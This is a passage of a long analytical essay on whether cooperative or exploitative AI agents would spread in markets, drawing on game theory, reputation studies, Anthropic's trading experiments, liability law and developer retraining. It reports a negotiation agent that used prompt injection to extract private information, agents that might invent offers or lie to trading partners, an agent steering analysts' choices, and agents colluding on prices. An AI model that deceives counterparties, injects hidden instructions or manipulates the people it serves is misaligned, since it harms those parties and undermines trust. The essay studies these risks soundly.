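A cheated partner can also leave, which requires no information about anyone else. In 2004, Athena Aktipis studied a strategy of this kind called "walk away". An agent that follows it always cooperates, stays with a partner who cooperates, and leaves one who defects instead of retaliating.

Suppose that every partner an exploiter meets follows this strategy. The exploiter gets 5 points in the first round and then has to find someone new. If the search takes s rounds, in which it earns nothing, it averages

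5/(1 + s)

points a round. A cooperator with a settled partner earns 3, so the exploiter does worse once s is more than two thirds. An exploiter that spends one round searching for every round it plays averages only 2.5.

Software may be able to find a new partner almost instantly. If the search takes no time, and a share p of new partners cooperate while the rest defect, an exploiter averages 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, points a round. That is more than 3 whenever more than half of new partners cooperate. Without reputation, exit can therefore help exploiters, because a partner who leaves lets the exploiter move on to someone new, while one who stayed and played tit for tat would hold it to 1 point a round.

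However, p is the share of cooperators among agents looking for a partner, and cooperators stop looking once they have found each other. Suppose that 80% of agents follow the walk-away strategy and 20% always defect, that search is free and that settled partnerships sometimes end by chance. Once the numbers have stabilised, the results depend on how long the partnerships last:

| Average length of a cooperative partnership | Share of searchers who cooperate | Exploiter's points a round | Cooperator's points a round |
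|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 35% | 2.38 | 2.74 |
| 10 rounds | 44% | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| 2 rounds | 70% | 3.81 | 2.47 |

Cooperators do better than exploiters when partnerships last about 12 rounds or more, even though no agent knows another's record. When partnerships are short, most of the agents looking for a partner are cooperators, and exploiters do very well. A fast-growing market would also favour exploiters, because trusting newcomers would keep arriving.

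Cooperators can also make new relationships unattractive to cheats. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, analyse players who follow a fixed sequence of moves and start again whenever their moves differ. Their model contains no language models. They show that a stable cooperative sequence has to open with mutual defection, the "hazing period". With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and patient players, this period has to last at least two rounds. If it lasted one round, a player who cheated as soon as cooperation began would earn 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, which averages 3, the same as cooperating. With two rounds of hazing, the cheat would earn 1, 1, 5 repeatedly, which averages 2.33.

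This protection makes each honest player lose 4 points at the start of every new relationship. Russell and colleagues also find that populations tend to settle on longer hazing periods than they need.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that honesty can be an advantage if other people can see it. Someone who blushes when lying will find it hard to cheat but is easy to trust, so honest people can avoid cheats from the start by choosing one another, and share the gains even from a single deal. Frank expected some cheats to remain because checking a partner takes effort, and people check less when most partners are honest.

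### Agents that can read each other's code

Software could make its disposition visible by showing its code, which people can't do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use this information. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

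That could be accurate enough for Frank's mechanism. Suppose honest agents judge any partner correctly 88% of the time, cooperate with those they judge honest and defect against the rest. Two honest agents then average 2.87 points each, a little below 3 because they sometimes misjudge each other. A constant defector averages 1.48 against an honest agent. If defectors are rare, honest agents keep an advantage as long as their accuracy is above about 63%. But the strategies in the test came from a public library, and accuracy could be much lower on code written to mislead a reader.

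Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs under three sets of instructions. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, deceptive agents were allowed to mislead their opponents through their code, and plain maximisers were told only to maximise their score. Each program received the opponent's code when it ran, and after every game the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own.

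The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often but did not score much more than their opponents. All three kinds generally scored highest with a cooperative partner. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would change if kinds that scored above average became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, plain maximisers replaced both other kinds.

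Being able to read code therefore didn't reliably favour honest agents. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first game, and later relied mainly on how the opponent had played. Deployed agents would be harder to inspect, because firms have reasons to keep their prompts secret and nobody can read a language model's weights as they would a short Python program.

### How language models respond to a partner's record

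Vallinder and Hughes tested indirect reciprocity with selection. Each population had 12 agents, all running on the same model, and every agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a donor could give any number of its units, and the recipient got double that amount. No two agents met twice, and they didn't know how many rounds they would play. A donor saw what the recipient had given the last time it was a donor, what the partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, five times for each of three models.

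Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, and only in three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population's initial generosity must be above some threshold for it to grow, although five runs are too few to establish this. With GPT-4o, resources declined in all five runs. One of its first-generation strategies opened with a donation of 20%, and one from the tenth generation opened with 6%. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed.

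A lack of information doesn't explain GPT-4o's failure. Recipients gained twice what donors gave up, so Nowak and Sigmund's condition for cooperation required donors to know more than half of the records, and from the second round on they could always see the recipient's latest donation. The survival rule may have discouraged giving, because only half the agents survived and every donation therefore helped a rival. Helping a rival matters more among 12 agents than among thousands. Huynh and colleagues likewise found that selection favoured different models at different population sizes.

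Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish by giving up 1 unit for every 2 units they took from the recipient. Claude's populations did better with this option, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's populations punished in 14% and ended up much poorer. So the option to punish can support cooperation or destroy wealth, depending on the model.

Because each population ran on a single model, the experiment can't show whether an exploitative model would spread among cooperative ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested different models against each other, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, an investment game that depends on trust, and a pricing game in which each seller gains by slightly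 undercutting the other. In a single round of the unmodified games, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players changed partners every round but saw what the new partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed them the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party whose rules everyone knew in advance. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did.

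The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0% is what the models would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and calculated what would happen if users kept moving to the ones that earned more.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
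| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection made outcomes slightly worse when no mechanism was in place, but produced almost full cooperation with repetition, mediation or contracts. This is strong evidence that selection on earnings does not always favour ruthless agents. But calculating the effect of selection requires a score for each pairing of models, and Tewolde and colleagues could not do this for reputation because partners kept changing. Their finding that selection strengthens cooperation therefore doesn't cover reputation.

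Reputation also raised earnings much less than repetition did. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation, although for reputation the proof uses the fuller version of the records. The weak result must come from how the models played. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, so a bad record hurt that partner. But a good record brought little reward. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. This difference could reflect a general decline in cooperation over time, since partners without a record appeared only in the first round.

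The two Gemini versions earned the least under reputation, although they did best overall. In two of the games, the other models tended to free-ride or undercut in the first round, but the Gemini versions did not. They may have earned less because they cooperated with strangers that then exploited them. The margins of error are wide, but if this explanation is right, a record of the last three rounds was not enough to protect the more cooperative models.

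How much information about a partner is best remains unclear. In the donor game, shortening the chain of information about a partner from three steps to one weakened cooperation in Claude's populations and ended it in Gemini's. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues found that models earned less when they saw more, though the difference was small relative to the margins of error. Cooperation under reputation also rose when another round was less likely, contrary to the incentives. The models may handle long raw histories poorly.

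### Gossip between agents

Agents may do better with a past partner's judgment of another agent than with a list of that agent's moves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), recipients in a donor game broadcast a message about the donor to everyone, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. No pair met twice, and each agent had instructions to pursue only its own interest. Without these messages, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never donated, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%.

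Zhu and colleagues report that gossip consistently increased cooperation across the eight models they tested. Agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors, and a simple good-or-bad label could not fully replace the messages. They also found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated only when a reputation made it worthwhile, while ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it didn't benefit them. If reasoning models come to dominate a market, agents' conduct will depend more on whether that market has a working reputation system.

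Their mathematical analysis supports this. If only the two players involved learn what happened, constant defection is the only stable strategy for selfish agents. With public messages, cooperation becomes possible if agents value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one, where c is the cost of helping and b is its benefit. If helping costs 1 and is worth 3, that threshold is one third. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because constant defection also remains stable, since no agent gains by helping others who will ignore the messages.

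### Models that choose their partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents gossip and leave their partners. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner, gave it a score between −1 and 1 and decided whether to keep the partner for future rounds. An agent that heard gossip about another agent it had already met could also drop that agent as a result. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, an investment game and a game about contributing to a shared resource.

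Without this system, exploitation spread and cooperation broke down in all three games. With it, agents with good reputations formed lasting clusters and cut off those that defected. Removing any one component reduced cooperation, which suggests that reputation and exit each contributed. But Ren and colleagues did not copy successful agents or remove unsuccessful ones, so their experiment doesn't show which agents would spread. An isolated exploiter earns less, but a firm could replace it with a cooperative agent or give it a new name.

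Exploiters without a known record still need partners who trust strangers. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some models would make easy targets. People in the comparison data cooperated much less when their partners kept changing, but most of the small open models it tested stayed highly cooperative or became more so. In the exit example, an exploiter could earn close to 5 points a round in a population of such models if search were free. It would earn about 1 point a round among the newer commercial models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, because those models also defect against strangers. Honest agents would find it hard to start a relationship in that population too.

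Cutting off an agent isn't always good for everyone else. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents for different firms might cooperate to manipulate prices. Sellers' agents could use the same gossip and exclusion against an agent that undercuts them, which would then have a bad reputation even though it benefits customers.

### New names and false reviews

A record restrains a cheat only if the cheat can't discard it. On the internet, as Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick discussed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), someone with a bad reputation can often return under a new name. Established users then have reason to distrust every newcomer, and honest newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they prove themselves. The hazing period in Russell and colleagues' model works in a similar way.

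Another solution is to make new names expensive. Suppose an exploiter can cheat n partners before warnings spread, and partners then refuse to deal with it until it buys a new name. It gains 2 points more from each partner than an honest agent would, so a new name has to cost more than 2n points to make cheating unprofitable. For ten partners that is 20 points, or about seven rounds of honest cooperation. If an agent can deal with 1,000 partners at once, before the first one complains, a new name has to cost more than 2,000 points. A deposit that deters a human trader could therefore be far too small to deter software.

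Names that are easy to replace would be especially harmful if agents treated strangers well. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment cooperated more with partners who had no record than with partners who had just cooperated. If that holds in a real market, an exploiter would do better by taking a new name every day than by keeping a good reputation.

False reviews weaken reputation by making records less informative. Suppose again that helping costs 1 and is worth 3, and that 60% of donors look up a partner's record. That is well above the one third that Nowak and Sigmund's condition requires. But if fake praise hides 45% of the bad records, only 33% of donors will recognise a free rider, which is just below that threshold. False accusations do similar damage, because honest agents lose some of the benefit of being honest.

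Zhu and colleagues report that their agents coped with untruthful gossip, including gossip spread by colluding groups, by checking messages against their own experience. This should work well in a small community where agents have dealt with many of those who write the messages. It will help less in a large marketplace, where an agent may have no experience of either the seller or the reviewers. Software can also write reviews in bulk, and one owner could run both the seller and the agents that review it favorably.

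Ren and colleagues found that their agents, unlike people, preferred to pass on positive gossip. An exploiter suffers only when bad news spreads, so agents that mostly exchange praise could gossip often and still get little warning about exploiters, even if every report is honest.

### Whose record it is

Each player in a tournament has one identity, but a deployed agent combines a model from one company with a prompt from another, and acts for a principal who can replace either. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of an assistant that books tables at many restaurants and cancels most of them at the last minute. The restaurants could hold this against the individual agent, the model it runs on or the person it was booking for.

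A record for the individual agent is the most precise, but also the easiest to escape, because the user can delete the agent and set up an identical one. Even if the name stays the same, the record may stop being accurate, since the user can change the prompt or switch models.

A record for the model is harder to escape, because the developer can't keep renaming a popular product. But it would be a poor guide to any particular agent. Pal and colleagues found that a single added sentence made several mostly cooperative models defect almost constantly. Restaurants that refused all bookings from one model would also punish thousands of users who had never cancelled. Each user would bear only a tiny part of the damage from their own cancellations, the same problem that let selfish agents take over in large anonymous groups.

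A record for the principal avoids most of these problems. A firm has a legal name, a bank account and customers it wants to keep, so it can't easily start again under a new name. The record stays with the firm when it changes its prompt or its model, and it covers all the firm's agents. But partners need a reliable way to find out whom an agent acts for, and some principals will prefer to stay anonymous. A partner can refuse to deal with an agent that won't identify its principal, but only if enough other agents will identify theirs.

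## What users and firms choose when they pick an agent

A firm that is responsible for its agents' conduct has a reason to restrain them, which is roughly what Boudry and Friederich expect principals to do. But economists showed in the 1980s that an owner who wants only profit can gain by delegating to an agent more aggressive than the owner.

### Why a firm might send an aggressive agent

*Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (John Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, 1987) study how owners reward the managers who compete on their behalf. An owner may reward a manager for sales as well as profit, because competitors who know about the reward will react to it. Economists call this strategic delegation, and it applies equally well to software, where the owner gives an instruction instead of a reward.

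Suppose two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price starts at 12 above the unit cost and falls by 1 for every unit that either firm produces. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first one earns

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

An agent that maximises this profit produces (12 − q₂)/2. If both firms use such agents, each produces 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16.

Now the first firm tells its agent to count every unit sold as worth 3 more than the profit on it. The agent's best output rises to (15 − q₂)/2. The rival's agent takes this into account and cuts back, because the first firm's extra output lowers the price. The firms end up producing 6 and 3 units at a margin of 3, so the aggressive firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9.

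The rival can do the same. When each firm chooses the best instruction against the other's, both add 2.4 per unit instead of 3, both produce 4.8 units and both earn 11.52. The table gives the first firm's profit, then the rival's:

| | Rival's agent maximises profit | Rival's agent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm's agent maximises profit** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **First firm's agent is aggressive** | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |

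This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners. Neither can escape it alone, because a firm that went back to a plain profit-maximiser while its rival kept the 2.4 would earn only 10.24.

The example suggests that sensible principals will not always prefer restrained agents, but "aggressive" here means selling more than is good for profit. Nobody lies or breaks an agreement, and customers benefit because the margin they pay falls from 4 to 2.4.

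### When toughness backfires

The incentive reverses if the firms compete on price. Suppose they sell similar products that cost nothing to make, and each sells 12 units, minus 3 times its own price, plus 2 times its rival's price. Two profit-maximising agents each charge 3 and earn 27. If the first firm's agent visibly commits to a price of 2.40, the rival's best response is to drop to 2.80, and the first firm earns 24.96. If the agent commits to 3.60 instead, the rival raises its price to 3.20. The first firm then earns 27.36 and the rival 30.72.

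A rival that expects aggression produces less when firms compete on quantity, but cuts its prices when they compete on price. In the price game, Fershtman and Judd's owners therefore discourage their managers from chasing sales. An owner needs to know how rivals will react before deciding how aggressive an agent should be. A less aggressive agent isn't necessarily good for the public, since customers pay more when both firms compete less aggressively.

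Many agents will bargain instead, and in bargaining, inflexible agents gain less as they become more common. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 60 for something the seller would sell for as little as 40. Two flexible agents settle on 50 and gain 10 each. If the seller knows that the buyer's agent can't go above 45, they settle on 45, and the buyer gains 15 to the seller's 5. But if the seller's agent also refuses anything below 55, they make no deal. If users copied whoever earned more, inflexible agents would spread only until they made up half the population. Both kinds would then average 7.5, less than the 10 they would get if all agents were flexible.

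### Whether rivals can see the instructions

In the quantity game, an aggressive instruction raises the firm's profit only because the rival knows about it. A rival that can't see the instruction has no reason to reduce its output from 4 to 3. If the first firm's agent produces 6 anyway, the margin falls to 2 and the firm earns 12 instead of 16. Michael Katz showed in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that hidden contracts of this kind give the owner no advantage in the simplest cases.

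Even an announcement might not convince the rival. Once the rival has cut back to 3 units, the first firm would do best to produce 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. So it has a reason to announce an aggressive agent and quietly run an ordinary one, and a rival that suspects this won't cut back.

Firms that build shopping agents keep the agents' instructions private, and those instructions vary between agents, according to Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*. That weakens the case for strategic delegation among today's agents. Rivals might still infer an agent's instructions from its past behaviour, but they can't reliably infer them from the model it runs on.

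Verified instructions would change this. Anthropic is considering digitally signed documents that confirm a user's instructions and the rules an agent must follow, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Such a document could help an honest agent win a partner's trust. It could also make the tough strategy work by proving that a buyer's agent can't go above 45.

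### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a small marketplace in December 2025 to find out how agents do when they bargain for real people. The 69 participants all worked at the company's San Francisco office, and each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without checking back with anyone.

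Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference or which copy was real. In the real one, which used only Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their owners later met to exchange the goods.

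Users of the stronger model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the mean price was about $20 and the median $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

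Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Selection by earnings requires users to know what another agent would have earned, because otherwise they can't tell that theirs is earning too little. In the imitation model, users tell each other how well they did. In a real market, they may depend on published comparisons or on recommendations such as Payne and Alloui-Cros's remark in favour of Gemini.

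Anthropic also compared participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining with the rest. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more. None of the effects was statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, and it concluded that the instructions hardly mattered.

The data are too weak for that conclusion. The margin of error on the buyers' result is about $4, so aggressive buyers may really have saved $3 an item, more than Opus saved its users. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in other ways.

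### Project Swap

Anthropic fixed both problems in a second experiment, *Project Swap*, published in September 2026. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, 201 in all according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. After a five-minute chat about what each person liked to read, an agent went onto an open trading floor to pitch that person's book and swap it for a better one. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

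Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half, the cooperative agents, also had to try to make sure that everyone went home with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones. Opus agents scored 0.12 higher than Haiku agents, so the choice of model affected scores six times as much as the instructions did.

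How fast would ruthless instructions spread with an advantage of 0.02? Willis and colleagues also scale earnings from 0 to 1. In their main experiment, a user who meets a peer with a different set-up switches with probability

1/(1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the peer's earnings minus the user's own. For a gap of 0.02, users switch to the ruthless set-up 50.5% of the times they meet it, and ruthless users switch away 49.5% of the time. Leaving out random changes, it would take about 220 rounds of copying for the ruthless share to rise from half to 90%. With a gap of 0.12, Opus would get there in about 37 rounds. If users reconsidered once a week, that would be a little over four years for ruthlessness and less than nine months for Opus. And this assumes that users can see the 0.02.

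Both kinds of instruction might matter less than what the agent knows. Agents ranked pairs of books the way their users did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to the agents' limited knowledge of their users' preferences and says the agents traded well. The comparison between ruthless and cooperative agents used Claude's version of each person's ranking, so it measures how well agents pursued what they believed their users wanted.

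### Skill, toughness and cheating

An agent can get a better price without treating anyone badly. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The Opus agent judged the market better, and nobody broke a promise in either sale.

Neither experiment tested the kind of ruthlessness seen in the tournaments, where an agent gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. The participants were colleagues who expected to see each other again, and people carried out the trades their agents had agreed on, so an agent had little opportunity to take payment and deliver nothing. The small advantage for "ruthless" agents in Project Swap is therefore evidence about hard bargaining and has little bearing on cheating.

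Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents cheated through prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that pushed the other side's agent to reveal private information, as Clubic reports. Yet warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones in the same research, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. An agent can be warm and still steal information, so a firm that instructs its agent to be friendly has not ruled out deceit.

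If users choose agents mainly by skill, the conduct of the most skilful models will spread with those models, even if it doesn't contribute to their success. Honesty would become more common if the strongest model happened to be honest, but dishonesty could spread in the same way just as easily. Price also matters. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents only to subscribers on certain paid ChatGPT plans, so some users will settle for a less capable agent whatever they think of its conduct.

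### What a principal can see

Principals can restrain an agent only if they find out what it does. They might check each decision, read the agent's policy in advance or look at the results.

Checking every decision a busy agent makes is impractical. If the agent makes 1,000 deals a day, reviewing each for 30 seconds would take more than eight hours. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economy in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. An agent could refer only large or unusual deals to its user. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is considering how often agents should ask for guidance.

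Even then, the agent influences the decision it asks the user to make. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 data analysts worked with Claude. They repeatedly chose between two reasonable options, and a secret coin toss decided which one Claude would argue for. The analysts took Claude's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. Claude had instructions not to mislead them, but the researchers had deliberately made its preferences strong. Still, a user who approves deals one by one may mostly be approving the options the agent already favored.

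Willis and colleagues prefer oversight of the policy, because a developer can reject a dangerous strategy before anyone uses it. But this requires a strategy written in advance, as in their experiments, and most deployed agents don't have one. A firm can read its agent's prompt, but the model still decides what to do in each case.

An agent's instructions can be a poor guide to its results. In the common pool game, where players harvest a shared stock, groups of 64 players all using Gemini's "collective" strategies achieved only about 50% of the possible welfare. In the public goods game, Gemini's "selfish" strategies did well together because they often cooperated.

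Principals often have only results to judge an agent by. People will never see most exchanges between agents, as Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?*. A purchasing manager who sees a 5% fall in the price of parts can't tell whether the agent bargained well or invented a competing offer. The firm could find out by reading a sample of the transcripts. If the agent lied in one deal in a hundred, a person who read 300 random transcripts and could recognise a lie would have about a 95% chance of finding one. Most firms can afford this, so whether they do it depends largely on what they stand to lose if they don't.

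### Who is liable when an agent lies or breaks a promise

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a partner it cheats has to claim against a person or firm behind it, usually the one it acts for. General rules on contracts and false statements already cover much of what such agents do, although Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI that transacts on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Few laws deal specifically with these agents.

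Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If a firm's agent promises delivery by Friday and the goods don't arrive, the firm has broken its contract. The outcome is less clear when an agent promises something its principal never authorised. With a human agent, US courts ask whether the other party reasonably believed that the agent had authority. French law on *mandat*, the power to act for someone else, forbids representatives to exceed the power they were given. But as Clubic notes, an AI agent isn't a person, so these rules don't straightforwardly apply to it.

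Deceit by an agent is harder to prove, because fraud generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. In Project Deal, one agent told another that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks Claude was playing the role of a person online, and the agent's owner didn't help make up the story. If the false statement had been about the goods, the buyer might have struggled to prove fraud but could have had other remedies, such as cancelling the deal or claiming for negligence.

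In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligence because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. A California law in force since January 2026 similarly prevents anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

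Other jurisdictions are less settled. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales warned of "liability gaps", in which nobody is legally responsible for harm that an AI system causes. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data. A supplier that lost money to a deceptive purchasing agent would have to rely on national law.

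Liability also works poorly when each loss is small. If an agent cheated 10,000 partners out of $3 each, its owner would gain $30,000 and no partner would find it worthwhile to sue alone. A regulator or a joint lawsuit could recover the money, but only if someone noticed the pattern. And if a claim depends on what the firm knew, the firm has a reason not to read its agent's transcripts. Rules that hold firms responsible for their agents' statements, whether or not they knew about them, encourage firms to check the transcripts.

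### Agents that partners will deal with again

Principals may also want restraint for their own benefit. One participant in Project Deal told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", and he was prepared to earn less for that. A manufacturer that needs parts every week has even more reason to keep its supplier's goodwill, because a supplier that feels cheated may raise its prices, put other customers first or leave. Even an owner who cares only about money would choose a cooperative agent, as long as the reputation from one deal affects the next.

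The motive is weakest for someone selling a bike to a stranger, but it can also fail inside a firm that deals with the same suppliers for years. The agent formally acts for the firm, but a purchasing manager writes its prompt. A manager who earns a bonus for this quarter's savings and expects to change jobs next year may prefer an agent that presses suppliers hard now.

Professional duties solve part of this problem for human representatives. US stockbrokers, for example, must seek the best available price for their clients. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest AI agents may need a comparable certification and a test of whether they understand the person they represent. Such duties protect the client, so an agent could meet them and still exploit the other side. Lawyers are a better model because US professional rules also forbid them to lie to the opposing party about important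 facts. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how lawyers serve a client while respecting a fair outcome.

Many users will never say how their agent should treat the other side. Someone who asks an agent to sell a bike will probably mention the price and perhaps the deadline, and leave the rest to the model's defaults. Willis and colleagues propose testing whether default prompts that mention collective welfare would change which set-ups spread. Either the company that built the agent or the one that trained the model writes such defaults.

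## How developers' retraining changes which traits spread

The company that trains a model chooses its default prompt and also decides what the next version is like. Tournament winners left exact copies of themselves, but a firm that copies a profitable agent may find a few months later that the developer has replaced the underlying model, and the new one may cheat more or less than the old one. Zúñiga Bolívar's comparisons include changes in both directions. With some prompts, aggressive strategies earned more under Claude's newer model than under its predecessor, but less under OpenAI's newer model than under its predecessor.

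Copying can push a trait in one direction even without selection. In a control condition of their market experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. With only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance, but the model doing the rewording may also have tended to write prompts that made agents work more carefully. Retraining should push traits in one direction much more strongly, since developers intend to change how the model behaves.

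### How much correction it takes

Suppose that ruthless agents make up a share p of all agents and leave w copies for every copy an ordinary agent leaves. With each new version, retraining removes the trait from a share c of the ruthless copies and introduces it into a share a of the ordinary ones. The ruthless share in the next generation is then

[pw(1 − c) + (1 − p)a] / (1 − p + pw).

In a tournament, c and a are both zero, so any lasting advantage leads to a takeover. The table shows where the ruthless share settles for some illustrative values:

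| Copies per ordinary copy (w) | Trait removed (c) | Trait introduced (a) | Long-run ruthless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 5% | 77% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 5% | 32% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 5% | 20% |

With a 20% advantage in the market, ruthless agents could end up as three quarters or one seventh of the population, depending on what developers do. But c and a may also depend on the market. If a trait helps agents sell, a developer has less reason to remove it and may strengthen it.

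### What developers respond to

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes responses, OpenAI scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines signals including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Before a release, staff try out the model, run safety tests, and give the model to a small group of users to see whether those users prefer it.

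Sales, the law and publicity also influence how developers retrain their models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it advertised that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). US law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes.

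Most of these signals don't reveal when an agent cheats its trading partners, because the partners can't rate its answers. The developer will probably find out only if it tests for cheating, or if someone sues or goes to the press.

### Training on whatever wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) let an audience's choices alone decide how a model changed. They retrained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for three tasks: selling products from Amazon listings, campaigning for real congressional candidates, and writing social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each picked the one they preferred.

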